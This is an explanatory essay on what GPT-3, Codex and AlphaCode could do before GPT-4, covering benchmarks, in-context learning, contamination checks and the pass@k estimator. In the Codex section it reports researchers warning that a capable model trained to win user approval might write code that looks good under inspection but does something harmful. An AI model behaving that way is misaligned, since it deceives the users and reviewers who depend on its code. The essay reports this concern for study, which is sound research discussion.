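# What GPT-3, Codex, PaLM and Minerva could do before GPT-4, and what GPT-4 added

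## The systems, the tests and the dispute over GPT-4

GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network that learned from a very large amount of text to continue text that a user gives it. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the US test for admission to legal practice. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom tenth. GPT-4 was the latest in a series of systems that OpenAI, Google and DeepMind (a London laboratory with the same parent company as Google) had described since May 2020. Some earlier systems could write working programs, explain jokes or solve competition mathematics problems.

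Within weeks of its release, GPT-4 figured in arguments about catastrophe. On 29 March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,000 researchers and technologists among the signatories. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* (2023), Yoshua Bengio wrote that he signed because of "an unexpected acceleration" and probably would not have done so a year earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, had just left Google to speak about the risks when he told an interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views, Fortune (2023) reported. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* attributes the change to the new language models, especially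 GPT-4.

Other researchers saw GPT-4 as more of the same. In the week of its release, the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors held an event to mark two years since their paper on "stochastic parrots", their name for systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. VentureBeat reported Bender's complaint that developers were ignoring the risks described in the paper while claiming to build "something that really understands".

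Whether GPT-4's abilities were a reason to change one's mind in March 2023 depends partly on which of them were new in kind, meaning that no earlier system had shown them above chance, and which were only stronger than before. Hinton's argument was mostly about speed. He compared the models of five years earlier with the current ones and projected the same difference forward. That argument depends on the models in between, and most people had seen few of them.

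Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked on AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, illustrated the underlying logic with numbers in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Suppose someone thinks a future model is 80% likely to be alarmingly capable, and would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. That person should already put the chance of catastrophe at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%, and should raise it by only eight points, to 50%, when the alarming model arrives. Someone who instead jumps from 10% to 50% either did not expect the model or had never worked out what it would mean. Carlsmith admits to something like the second mistake. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he used the new ones. People who had not expected such a model, including many experts, had good reason to change their estimates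 a lot.

### What a language model does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "happi" and "ness"). Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-3's vocabulary has about fifty thousand tokens.

Take the words "She put the kettle on to make some". A good model might give 60% to "tea", 25% to "coffee" and 0.1% to "gravel". If the real text continues with "tea", the model's error on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave, −ln 0.6, or about 0.5. If the text continues with "coffee" the error is 1.4, and with "gravel" 6.9. The loss is the average of these errors over a long stretch of text:

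L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

Lower is better. A model that spread its bets evenly over fifty thousand tokens would have a loss of about 10.8.

The parameters are the numbers inside the network that determine those probabilities. Training goes through text in batches and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real next token more probable. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which was about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3. To write text, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

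Researchers can give an exam to a text predictor by having it continue the text of each question. After "17 × 3 =", the most probable continuation in a well-written text is "51", so a model that predicts well enough gets the answer right. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict the next token in a document, then adjusted it using human judgements of its answers.

Loss doesn't directly measure ability, though. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the model gives the true next token about 10% more probability on (geometric) average. Nobody can tell from that number alone whether the model can now write a sorting program, so researchers also need tests with right and wrong answers.

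### The systems from 2020 to 2023

Dates are those of the first paper or announcement. Size is the number of parameters in the largest version, where the maker published it. The last column shows whether people outside the company could enter prompts and see the output.

| Date | System | Maker | Parameters | Access for outsiders at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (text) | OpenAI | 175 billion | From June 2020 by application; open sign-up from November 2021 |
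| July 2021 | Codex (program code) | OpenAI | 12 billion | Limited previews, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot |
| February 2022 | AlphaCode (programming contests) | DeepMind | 41 billion | No |
| April 2022 | PaLM (text) | Google | 540 billion | No |
| April 2022 | Flamingo (images and text) | DeepMind | 80 billion | No |
| May 2022 | Gato (text, images, games, a robot arm) | DeepMind | 1.2 billion | No |
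| June 2022 | Minerva (mathematics and science) | Google | 540 billion | No |
| During 2022 | GPT-3.5 (text and code) | OpenAI | Not published | Yes, for developers; for everyone through ChatGPT from 30 November 2022 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (text and images) | OpenAI | Not published | Yes, for paying ChatGPT users; waiting list for developers |

Between February and June 2022, Google and DeepMind announced five systems, none of which the public could use. VentureBeat noted that Google announced a developer interface for PaLM only in the week of GPT-4's release. So most people compared GPT-4 with ChatGPT, which for many was the first language model they had used. People who had read the PaLM and Minerva papers were comparing GPT-4 with quite different systems.

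People who changed their minds in 2023 may already have read the earlier papers. A paper's examples are ones its authors picked, and a test score may not carry over to the questions a reader cares about. Using a system oneself is a check on both. Someone who discounted Google's claims in 2022 because nobody outside could verify them, and then found that GPT-4 did similar things on demand, had learned that the claims were probably sound, which is different from discovering a new ability.

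The sizes in the table are a limited guide to what the models can do. Codex has under a tenth of GPT-3's parameters but writes far better programs, because OpenAI trained it further on code. Minerva is the same size as PaLM and is PaLM with additional training on scientific and mathematical text. GPT-4 can't be compared by size because OpenAI withheld that figure, along with the training compute and how it built the training data, citing competition and safety.

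### Four tests

The papers on these systems repeatedly use four sets of questions. Scores depend a good deal on the test conditions, such as whether the prompt includes a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) and whether the model gets one attempt or many.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), released in September 2020, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, many of them from practice material for real exams. In a typical physics question, a dropped ball accelerates downward at 9.8 m/s², and the test taker must choose the acceleration of a ball just after it is thrown downward, ignoring air resistance. The options are (A) 9.8 m/s², (B) more, (C) less, and (D) impossible to say without the speed of the throw. The answer is A. Random guessing scores about 25%. *Language models surprised us* (2023), a post in the AI newsletter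 Planned Obsolescence, puts expert level at 89.8%, which corresponds to the 95th percentile of human test takers within a subject. The best models now score higher. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists several leading models above 90%.

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each takes a few steps of basic arithmetic. For example, if Natalia sells hair clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, how many does she sell altogether? (48 + 24 = 72.) The hard part for a language model is keeping the steps in order, because an early mistake makes the final answer wrong and only that answer is scored. Models had little room left to improve on GSM8K well before 2026, since Anthropic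 reported 96.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

MATH is much harder. It contains 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions for school students, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty, and the solver must produce the answer instead of choosing it from a list. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) gives an example from the top level: find the smallest odd prime that divides 2019⁸ + 1. Trying primes one after another works but is slow. It is quicker to notice that any such prime must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 16, so the first candidates are 17, which fails, and 97, which works. MATH's creators gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. Scores ranged from about 40%, for a doctoral student in computer science, to 90%, for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 even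 fairly modest models can solve nearly all the problems. Jiang, Fang and Yu got correct answers 96% to 97% of the time by choosing for each question among ten model configurations, nine of which were compressed to save memory.

HumanEval, which OpenAI published with Codex in July 2021, tests programming. Each of its 164 tasks gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. One task asks for a function that takes a list of numbers and a threshold and returns True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. Given the list 1.0, 2.8, 3.0 and a threshold of 0.3, it should return True. The grader runs each program on a set of test inputs and passes it only if every output is right, so a program that merely looks correct is likely to fail. The test covers only short, self-contained functions, so a high score is weak evidence of skill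 on large pieces of software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 92% of the tasks in June 2024, according to Anthropic, so the models of 2026 can improve on that score by only about a dozen tasks.

Scores this high have made the four tests nearly useless for ranking current models, and developers have stopped relying on them. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment*, OpenAI and Anthropic report no results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The paper adds that a developer may also leave out a test because of cost or marketing. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question instead of four, now also does little to separate the best models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading 15 between 87% and 91.2%.

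Errors in the tests also start to matter when scores are near the top of the scale. Stanford HAI puts the rate of invalid questions at 42% for GSM8K, but this is probably the rate among the 50 most suspicious questions, not the whole test. The accompanying chart plots "precision@50", which normally means the share of those 50 that turn out to be faulty. If so, the review found 21 faulty questions, enough to make a comparison between 96% and 97% unreliable but far too few to explain a gap of thirty points.

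Gaps of that size were normal in the years before GPT-4. When MMLU was released in 2020, most models scored close to 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The best model solved about 7% of the problems in MATH when that test was released in 2021.

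## GPT-3 (2020): learning a task from examples in the prompt

Until 2020, researchers who wanted a language model to do well at a particular task usually fine-tuned it. They took a model already trained on general text and adjusted its parameters to fit thousands to hundreds of thousands of solved examples of the task. Fine-tuning gives good scores, but every task needs its own dataset, and the model may do badly on questions that look different from the ones it trained on.

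Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3 and put the task into the prompt instead. In one of their tests the model must restore a word after someone has inserted random symbols between its letters. A prompt for it could look like this:

```
Remove the extra symbols and write the word.
g!a.r/d e-n = garden
w?i/n.d!o w = window
p.i!c/t u.r-e =
```

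A model that has picked up the pattern will give "picture" as the most probable continuation. This prompt is few-shot because it has two solved lines. With one solved line it would be one-shot, and with only the instruction it would be zero-shot. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens at a time, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples. On this test it restored 8% of the words with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred.

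GPT-3's parameters do not change when the prompt contains examples. The examples affect its output only because they are part of the text it is continuing. If the user starts a new prompt without them, their effect is gone, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its adjusted parameters. Brown and colleagues call this use of examples in-context learning, and they say the name leaves open whether the model learns anything.

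OpenAI had already tried the method in 2019 on GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the results were poor. GPT-2 got 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, while GPT-3 got 30% with examples in the prompt.

### Eight models of different sizes

To find out how much of this came from size, the team trained eight models with the same design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each read 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some books and Wikipedia. The team then ran all eight on the same tests with zero, one and many examples. (On multiple-choice tests they compared the probabilities that the model gave to each option.)

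Averaged over the 42 tests scored by accuracy, zero-shot results improved steadily with model size and few-shot results improved faster, so larger models gained more from the examples. With a hundred examples, the smallest model scored 0.1% on the symbol-removal test, the 13-billion-parameter model 27% and GPT-3 67%. Brown and colleagues warn against treating the combined average as a rigorous benchmark. On some tests the examples made little or no difference. GPT-3 scored between 88% and 90% on the Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to, however many examples it had.

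The model sizes are also unevenly spaced. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is roughly two to three times as large as the one before, but GPT-3, at 175 billion, is more than thirteen times as large as the next largest. Several abilities seem to appear suddenly in GPT-3, but without models of intermediate size, we can't tell whether the rise was sudden or steep but gradual. Still, readers in 2020 could see that scores were rising with size and had not levelled off, and some people changed their minds about AI then, three years before GPT-4.

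### What GPT-3 could do

TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, such as which twentieth-century artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase* (Marcel Duchamp). GPT-3 had to answer from memory. It got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. The best fine-tuned model that also worked from memory had scored 60.5%, and GPT-3's one-shot score equalled that of a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. Model size made a much bigger difference than the examples, which added only seven points. The smallest model, also given 64 examples, got 7%. TriviaQA therefore measured how many facts GPT-3 had absorbed more than how well it could learn from a prompt.

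Arithmetic is a better test of that, because researchers can generate new problems at will. The team wrote 2,000 random problems of each type, in the form "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers. GPT-3's few-shot scores were:

| Number of digits | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

It also got 29.2% on two-digit multiplication and 21.3% on short expressions with brackets, such as 9 × (7 + 5). The 13-billion-parameter model solved about half of the two-digit addition and subtraction problems and under 10% of everything else.

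GPT-3 can't simply have memorised the answers. There are a million possible additions of two numbers below 1,000, and when the team searched the training text for 2,000 addition and 2,000 subtraction problems from the test, they found only 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. They searched for only two ways of writing each problem, so they may have missed a few. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation. But its method was unreliable, because its accuracy collapses with five-digit numbers, while someone who had mastered carrying would do nearly as well with five digits as with three.

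The team also gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked for a sentence using each. When told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, it wrote as someone who had been given one by an uncle and loved to play it at home. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, it used the past tense "screeghed" in a slightly awkward sentence about two people who then eat ice cream. The team kept all five sentences and retried none. All were at least plausible, but the test was small and unscored, so it illustrates the ability more than it measures it.

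In the experiment closest to everyday use, people tried to tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from newser.com articles that were not in the training data. They gave the model three earlier news articles as examples, then had it write about 200 words under each headline. To avoid picking the best output by hand, they had a program choose the version closest in length to the human article. For each model size, around 80 people in the US read a roughly even mix of real and generated articles and rated each one on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine".

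Excluding "I don't know" answers, people were right 86% of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model and 76% of the time about those from the 125-million-parameter model. For GPT-3 they were right 52% of the time, with a confidence interval of 49% to 54%, which is no better than guessing. A second experiment, with articles of about 500 words and headlines from Reuters, also gave 52%. For the most convincing fake, about a split in the United Methodist Church, only 12% of judgements were correct.

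By 2020, GPT-3 could write short news articles that members of the public couldn't distinguish from real ones. The test measured only whether the text read like news. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines, so its articles could be full of invented details, and participants were told not to look anything up. Brown and colleagues also report that longer samples sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves, or lost coherence.

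### What it could not do

GPT-3 did badly on several tests that require comparing two pieces of text. The table shows its few-shot scores next to the best fine-tuned results of the time.

| Test | What the model must do | GPT-3 | Best fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 3 | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 40.2% | 48.3% |
| RACE, high-school level | Answer multiple-choice questions from English exams | 46.8% | 90.0% |
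| QuAC | Answer questions in a dialogue about a passage | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1% |

(QuAC's score measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer.)

All seven smaller models scored almost exactly 33% on ANLI, the rate for random guessing. GPT-3 scored only slightly higher on the first two rounds, at 36.8% and 34.0%. On WiC it scored at chance, and rephrasing the prompt in several ways did not help. One explanation the team offers is that GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, which makes it harder to go back and compare parts of the text. Many of the models that did well on such tasks could process text in both directions.

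Despite its successes, GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. It could unscramble words, but even with a hundred examples it restored reversed words, such as "stcejbo" for "objects", less than 1% of the time. This may be partly because the model processes text as tokens rather than as separate letters. A year later, OpenAI tested GPT-3 on the HumanEval programming tasks, and it solved none.

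### Checking for test questions in the training data

GPT-3's training text came largely from the web, as did many of the tests, so some test questions could have been in the training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it can make a test measure memory instead of ability. The team tried to prevent it by deleting any passage that shared 13 consecutive words with a test. A bug made the filter miss long documents such as books, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

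To measure how overlap between the tests and the training text affected GPT-3's scores, OpenAI flagged every question that shared a run of words with the training text, usually 8 to 13 words, and scored GPT-3 again on the remaining questions. On a quarter of the tests, more than half the questions were flagged, yet most scores barely changed. The TriviaQA score went from 71.2% to 71.3%. On three reading tests, including QuAC, over 90% of the questions were flagged, but every match that the team inspected by hand contained only the passage and not the questions or answers.

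Two results did look doubtful. On PIQA, a test of practical common sense, GPT-3 scored three points lower on the questions that weren't flagged as possibly in its training data. A model 25 times smaller, which could have memorised much less, showed a similar drop, so the team suspects that the flagged questions were just easier. Of the 273 Winograd schemas, 132 appeared in the training data in a different format. The paper marks both scores with an asterisk and leaves out several tests that were almost entirely in the training data.

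This check is fairly thorough for copied text but weak for paraphrases, which share few long runs of words with the original. The clean questions may also be easier or harder than the rest, and QuAC had only 38 of them. The arithmetic and scrambled-word results are the least exposed to the problem because the team generated those questions itself.

### Does the model learn the task or recognise it?

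GPT-3 scored 76.9% on two-digit addition with no examples in the prompt and 99.6% with one solved sum. A single sum isn't enough to teach addition, so the example must have shown the model what kind of answer to give, using a skill it already had. Examples also helped on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Several fill-in-the-blank examples raised GPT-3's score from 76.2% to 86.4%, probably by making clear that the answer had to be exactly one word.

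Symbol removal looks different, since GPT-3 could hardly do it without examples and the task is unlikely to be common on the web. Brown and colleagues think GPT-3 probably learned the tasks with scrambled and invented words from the prompt, but must have learned translation during training.

The dispute matters because if examples only select a skill that the model acquired in training, few-shot prompting can't take it beyond the tasks in its training data. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated the two possibilities by changing the labels in the examples for 16 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. In one version they assigned "positive" and "negative" to the reviews at random. Those examples show the model what the task is but not which label fits which review, so any score above chance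 must come from recognition. In another version they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers and removed the instructions, so the model had to work out what the numbers stood for.

When the examples in the prompt had random labels, scores stayed flat as models and prompts grew. With eight examples, GPT-3's 350-million-parameter version beat chance by about ten points, and the 175-billion-parameter version did no better. When arbitrary numbers replaced the labels, small models did badly, but scores climbed steeply with model size. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did as well as it did with correct, meaningful labels. This also explains an earlier finding that correct labels hardly matter, because most of those experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

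The experiment is good evidence that larger models use the pairing of questions and answers, at least in classification, but it doesn't show how they use it. Pan and colleagues concede that a model could be matching the arbitrary numbers to concepts it already has, such as 1 to "positive", which would be a more sophisticated form of recognition. The improvement with size was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

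There may be no sharp line to draw. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) analyses the problem as one of probability, in which a model has a prior belief about which task it faces and each example shifts that belief:

odds of unusual task after *n* examples = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

Suppose a familiar reading of the prompt starts out 999 times as probable as an unusual one, and each example is nine times as probable under the unusual reading. After three examples, the unusual reading is still only about 0.73 times as probable as the familiar one (729/999). After four, it is more than six times as probable. The same calculation looks like recognition when the examples fit a familiar task and like learning when they don't. Under this calculation, no number of examples can make a task probable if the model gives it a prior probability of zero.

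In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) followed models through training and found that the two abilities, recognition and learning, compete. When they combined two small models adaptively, the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters.

Recent work supports both sides. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites research showing that transformers, the type of network behind all these systems, can simulate gradient descent, the adjustment process used in training, while reading a prompt. It treats this as proof that in-context learning is real and general. That seems too strong to me, since a network that can do this in principle might not do it after training on ordinary text. More direct evidence for learning comes from experiments in which models worked out mathematical functions they had not seen in training.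 *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) cites these experiments, along with work that links more varied training tasks to more general learning. It also cites evidence against learning, the finding that examples can help even when their labels are wrong.

The robotics survey also distinguishes between choosing a familiar task, combining familiar tasks and inferring an unfamiliar rule. GPT-3's sentence about the Gigamuru is probably a combination, because the model had already learned how people write about musical instruments and only had to attach a new name. The survey proposes testing whether a robot can infer an unfamiliar rule by showing it which size of object goes in which slot, with that kind of rule deliberately kept out of its training.

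*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on prompts where a nearby example suggests one answer and the rule suggests another. Most preferred the answer that fitted the rule, about a third preferred the copied answer, and a few were undecided. The models that followed the rule were also more accurate, but a model's score alone is not enough to tell whether it follows the rule or copies.

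Yang and colleagues also found that models partway through training began to prioritize the relevant parts of the prompt over misleading examples long before their accuracy rose above chance. This complicates the idea of an ability that is "new in kind". If the finding holds more widely, a score at chance is weak evidence that a model entirely lacks the ability. The smaller versions of GPT-3, which all scored 33% on ANLI, may have been closer to having it than their scores suggest.

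## Codex and AlphaCode (2021–2022): writing programs that pass tests

Given the first line of a Python function and a description of its purpose, GPT-3 sometimes wrote a simple program that worked, although OpenAI had not set out to teach it to code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested how much better GPT models would do after training on much more code. They called the new models Codex.

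### How OpenAI trained and tested Codex

In May 2020 the team collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. They removed files that were probably auto-generated or had very long lines, which left 159 GB. They then fine-tuned GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on this code for 100 billion tokens.

Chen and colleagues expected Codex to do better if its training started from GPT-3, which had already learned English, because the instructions in HumanEval are in English. Starting from GPT-3 made training faster, but the finished models were no better than models trained on code alone. The team suspects that there was so much code that the earlier training stopped mattering.

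Earlier researchers often graded generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. This works badly because changing a single character can change what a program does, and programs that look nothing alike can do the same job. When the Codex team scored programs by text overlap, wrong ones often scored higher than right ones. So they graded programs by running them against tests, about eight per problem on average, in an isolated environment in case any were harmful.

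OpenAI's researchers wrote HumanEval's problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published problems. For example, more than ten public repositories had solutions to problems from the programming contest site Codeforces.

Eight tests can miss a bug. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) read one passing program for each of 50 HumanEval problems that one of their own models had solved, and found that about 30% of the programs were wrong. Missed bugs probably inflate scores from many attempts more than scores from one, since each extra program is another chance for a wrong one to pass the tests.

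### One attempt or a hundred

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so it can write a different program each time it gets the same prompt. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of the model's k programs passes all the tests. Pass@1, or the single-sample score, is the share it solves with one program per problem.

For a single problem, if each program has a probability p of passing:

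chance that at least one of k programs passes = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Chen and colleagues give three examples of how much p varies. When the task was to add 1 to every number in a list, 90% of Codex's programs passed. When it was to add up the odd numbers in even positions, 17% passed. In the third task, Codex was given a function that scrambles a string by moving the first letter of each group of three to the end of the group, and had to write the function that undoes this. Only 0.5% of its programs passed, but with 100 programs, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

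In practice nobody knows p and researchers must estimate the score from a limited number of programs. The team generated n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and used this formula:

pass@k = average over all problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible sets of k programs that contain no correct one. If one of the 200 unscrambling programs passes, a random set of 100 contains it half the time, so the estimate for this problem is 50%. If none passes, the estimate is 0%, and if two pass, it is about 75%. No single run can give 39%, but the estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions of the experiment, which makes this an unbiased estimator. The average is right because any 100 of the 200 programs are 100 independent attempts, so the probability that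 they all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

Replacing p with c/n in the first formula is more obvious but gives too low a score, about 33% on average for the unscrambling problem. Worse, the error depends on how many programs the researchers generate, so two teams could report different scores for the same model.

The table shows the results on HumanEval. GPT-Neo and GPT-J are models from outside OpenAI whose training text was about 8% GitHub code.

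| Model | Parameters | Solved with one program | Solved within 100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 70.2% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

(For the largest Codex, Chen and colleagues give 70.2% in their summary and 72.3% in their own table.)

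The GPT-3 model that scored zero had 12 billion parameters, the same as the largest Codex, so the whole gain to 28.8% came from the extra training on code. The zero is weaker evidence of how the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 would score. A 300-million-parameter Codex beat GPT-J, which is twenty times its size.

Codex-S is Codex with further training on problems similar to HumanEval's. Much of the Python on GitHub is configuration files, scripts and other code unlike HumanEval's short functions, so the team built about 10,000 practice problems from programming-contest and interview-preparation sites. They made about 40,000 more by recording the inputs and outputs of functions in open-source projects while the projects' own tests ran. To remove broken problems, they had Codex try each one 100 times and discarded any it never solved, which also removed valid problems that were too hard for it.

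### Picking the right program without the tests

A score of 77.5% within 100 programs means that at least one of the 100 was correct for 77.5% of the problems, and running the tests identifies a correct one. A programmer who wants one suggestion while typing usually has no tests, so the software has to choose a program without them.

Chen and colleagues picked the program whose tokens the model had rated most likely on average, measured by log-probability. With Codex-S this solved 44.5% of the problems, against 37.7% for a single attempt and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose the program. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them could do slightly worse than picking at random, probably because each extra token lowers the total, which favors short programs. The team also trained a model to write descriptions of code, then picked the program from which that model was most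 likely to recover the original instructions. This beat picking at random but not picking by average log-probability.

So Codex could often produce a correct program, but there was no good way to identify it. The 67% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on HumanEval should be compared with the 28.8% and 37.7%, not the 70.2%.

### Bigger models and longer instructions

The team trained Codex in eight sizes, from 12 million to 12 billion parameters, and measured each model's loss on Python code that it had not seen in training. The losses fell close to a smooth curve, where N is roughly the number of parameters:

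loss ∝ (N / 59.2 million)^−0.13

Every tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by about 26%. Researchers had already found this kind of scaling law for ordinary text, and it survived the switch to code. The pass rates also rose smoothly. Single-sample scores went from 2.0% for the smallest model to 8.2% at 85 million parameters, 21.4% at 2.5 billion and 28.8% at 12 billion. No size at which Codex suddenly learned to program shows up in these results, and the steps between sizes are much smaller than the thirteenfold gap below the largest GPT-3. (OpenAI later used HumanEval to forecast GPT-4's pass rate.)

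Longer instructions caused much more trouble. The team wrote 13 simple string operations, such as "convert the string to lowercase" and "remove every third character from the string", and chained them into longer and longer descriptions. Each added operation cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three, so four extra operations would cut it by a factor of 16 to 81. A person who can program a chain of two can program a chain of ten. GPT-3's arithmetic got worse in a similar way as the numbers got longer.

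Codex also mixed up which operation applied to which variable. One prompt asked it to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of the four numbers. It changed y and x correctly, but did not subtract 4 from w and returned the product of only two of the numbers. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had taken one introductory course to solve more of HumanEval than Codex, even though Codex had trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code.

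Chen and colleagues found another failure that got worse as the models got larger. When the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it did after a clean prompt, and telling it to write correct code helped only a little. This makes sense for a model that continues text, since buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code. It also means that a test with clean prompts doesn't show what a careless user will get. They described the failure as a small case of misalignment, meaning that a model can do what the user wants but doesn't. Almost two years before GPT-4, they warned that a much more capable model that had learned to win users' approval might write code that looks good on careful inspection but does something harmful.

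### AlphaCode and programming contests

HumanEval problems mostly spell out what the function should do, while contest problems leave the solver to find a method. In one Codeforces problem of medium difficulty, the contestant gets two strings and has to type the first, one letter at a time. In place of any letter they may press Backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must decide whether this can produce the second string. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" if the contestant presses Backspace instead of the first and fourth letters, but it can't become "bb". The strings can be 100,000 letters long and the program has two seconds, so trying every combination would take too long. A good solution works backwards from the end, though nothing in the problem suggests this. If the last letters match, it moves on to the letters before them. If they don't, it drops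 two letters from the first string, the one that Backspace replaced and the one it deleted.

Codex did poorly on hard programming problems. On the hardest part of APPS, a collection of programming problems that includes contest questions, it solved 0.02% of the problems when it wrote one program for each and 3.2% when it wrote a thousand.

DeepMind announced AlphaCode, a system for such contests, in February 2022. Li and colleagues first trained models of up to 41 billion parameters on 715 GB of GitHub code in a dozen programming languages, then fine-tuned them on more than 13,000 contest problems, each with many human submissions. The training data labelled each submission as correct or incorrect, and the prompt for a new problem included the label for a correct solution.

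For each problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them varied, the team put random hints about difficulty and method into the prompts. Each problem came with one or two worked examples, and AlphaCode discarded every program that got them wrong, about 99% of the total. For roughly one problem in ten, no programs were left. For others, thousands could remain, many of them the same solution written differently. So a second model invented extra test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to ten in all. This could work without knowing the correct outputs for the invented inputs, because correct programs tend to agree and so often end up in a big group, while programs can be wrong in many different ways.

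This partly addresses the problem Chen and colleagues had with picking a program. It relies on the worked examples, which human contestants also get but a programmer in an editor often won't have.

### How well AlphaCode did

Contamination was a risk because people post their contest solutions online. Li and colleagues therefore used only training data from 14 July 2021 or earlier, and tested on newer problems. To check that this mattered, they took one solution to each training problem and submitted it to the test problems. These solutions solved 4.1% of the test problems when the training and test problems were split randomly, and none when they were split by date.

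On the newer problems, the best single model solved 34.2% of a first set when it generated a million programs per problem and submitted ten, and 29.6% of a later set when it generated 100,000. On the first set, it solved 21.0% with 1,000 programs per problem, 26.2% with 10,000 and 31.8% with 100,000, so each gain of a few percentage points took ten times as much computing. The total computing used to generate programs was of the same order of magnitude as that used for training.

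The team then simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, 54.3% of participants did better, which puts AlphaCode slightly below the middle. That share ranged from 20.9% to 73.9% across the contests. Rankings depend partly on speed, and AlphaCode's speed depends on how many chips it gets. The average would have been 48.4% under the most favourable assumptions about time and 77.2% under the least favourable.

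Li and colleagues also estimated that AlphaCode had a Codeforces rating of 1238, higher than 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. This is compatible with its average rank in the top 54.3% within contests, because stronger players probably enter more contests, which makes the field in any one contest tougher than the list of recent users. The average programmer is probably weaker at these contests than the people who choose to enter them. A year later OpenAI reported a rating of only 392 for GPT-4, which had neither AlphaCode's training on contests nor its million attempts.

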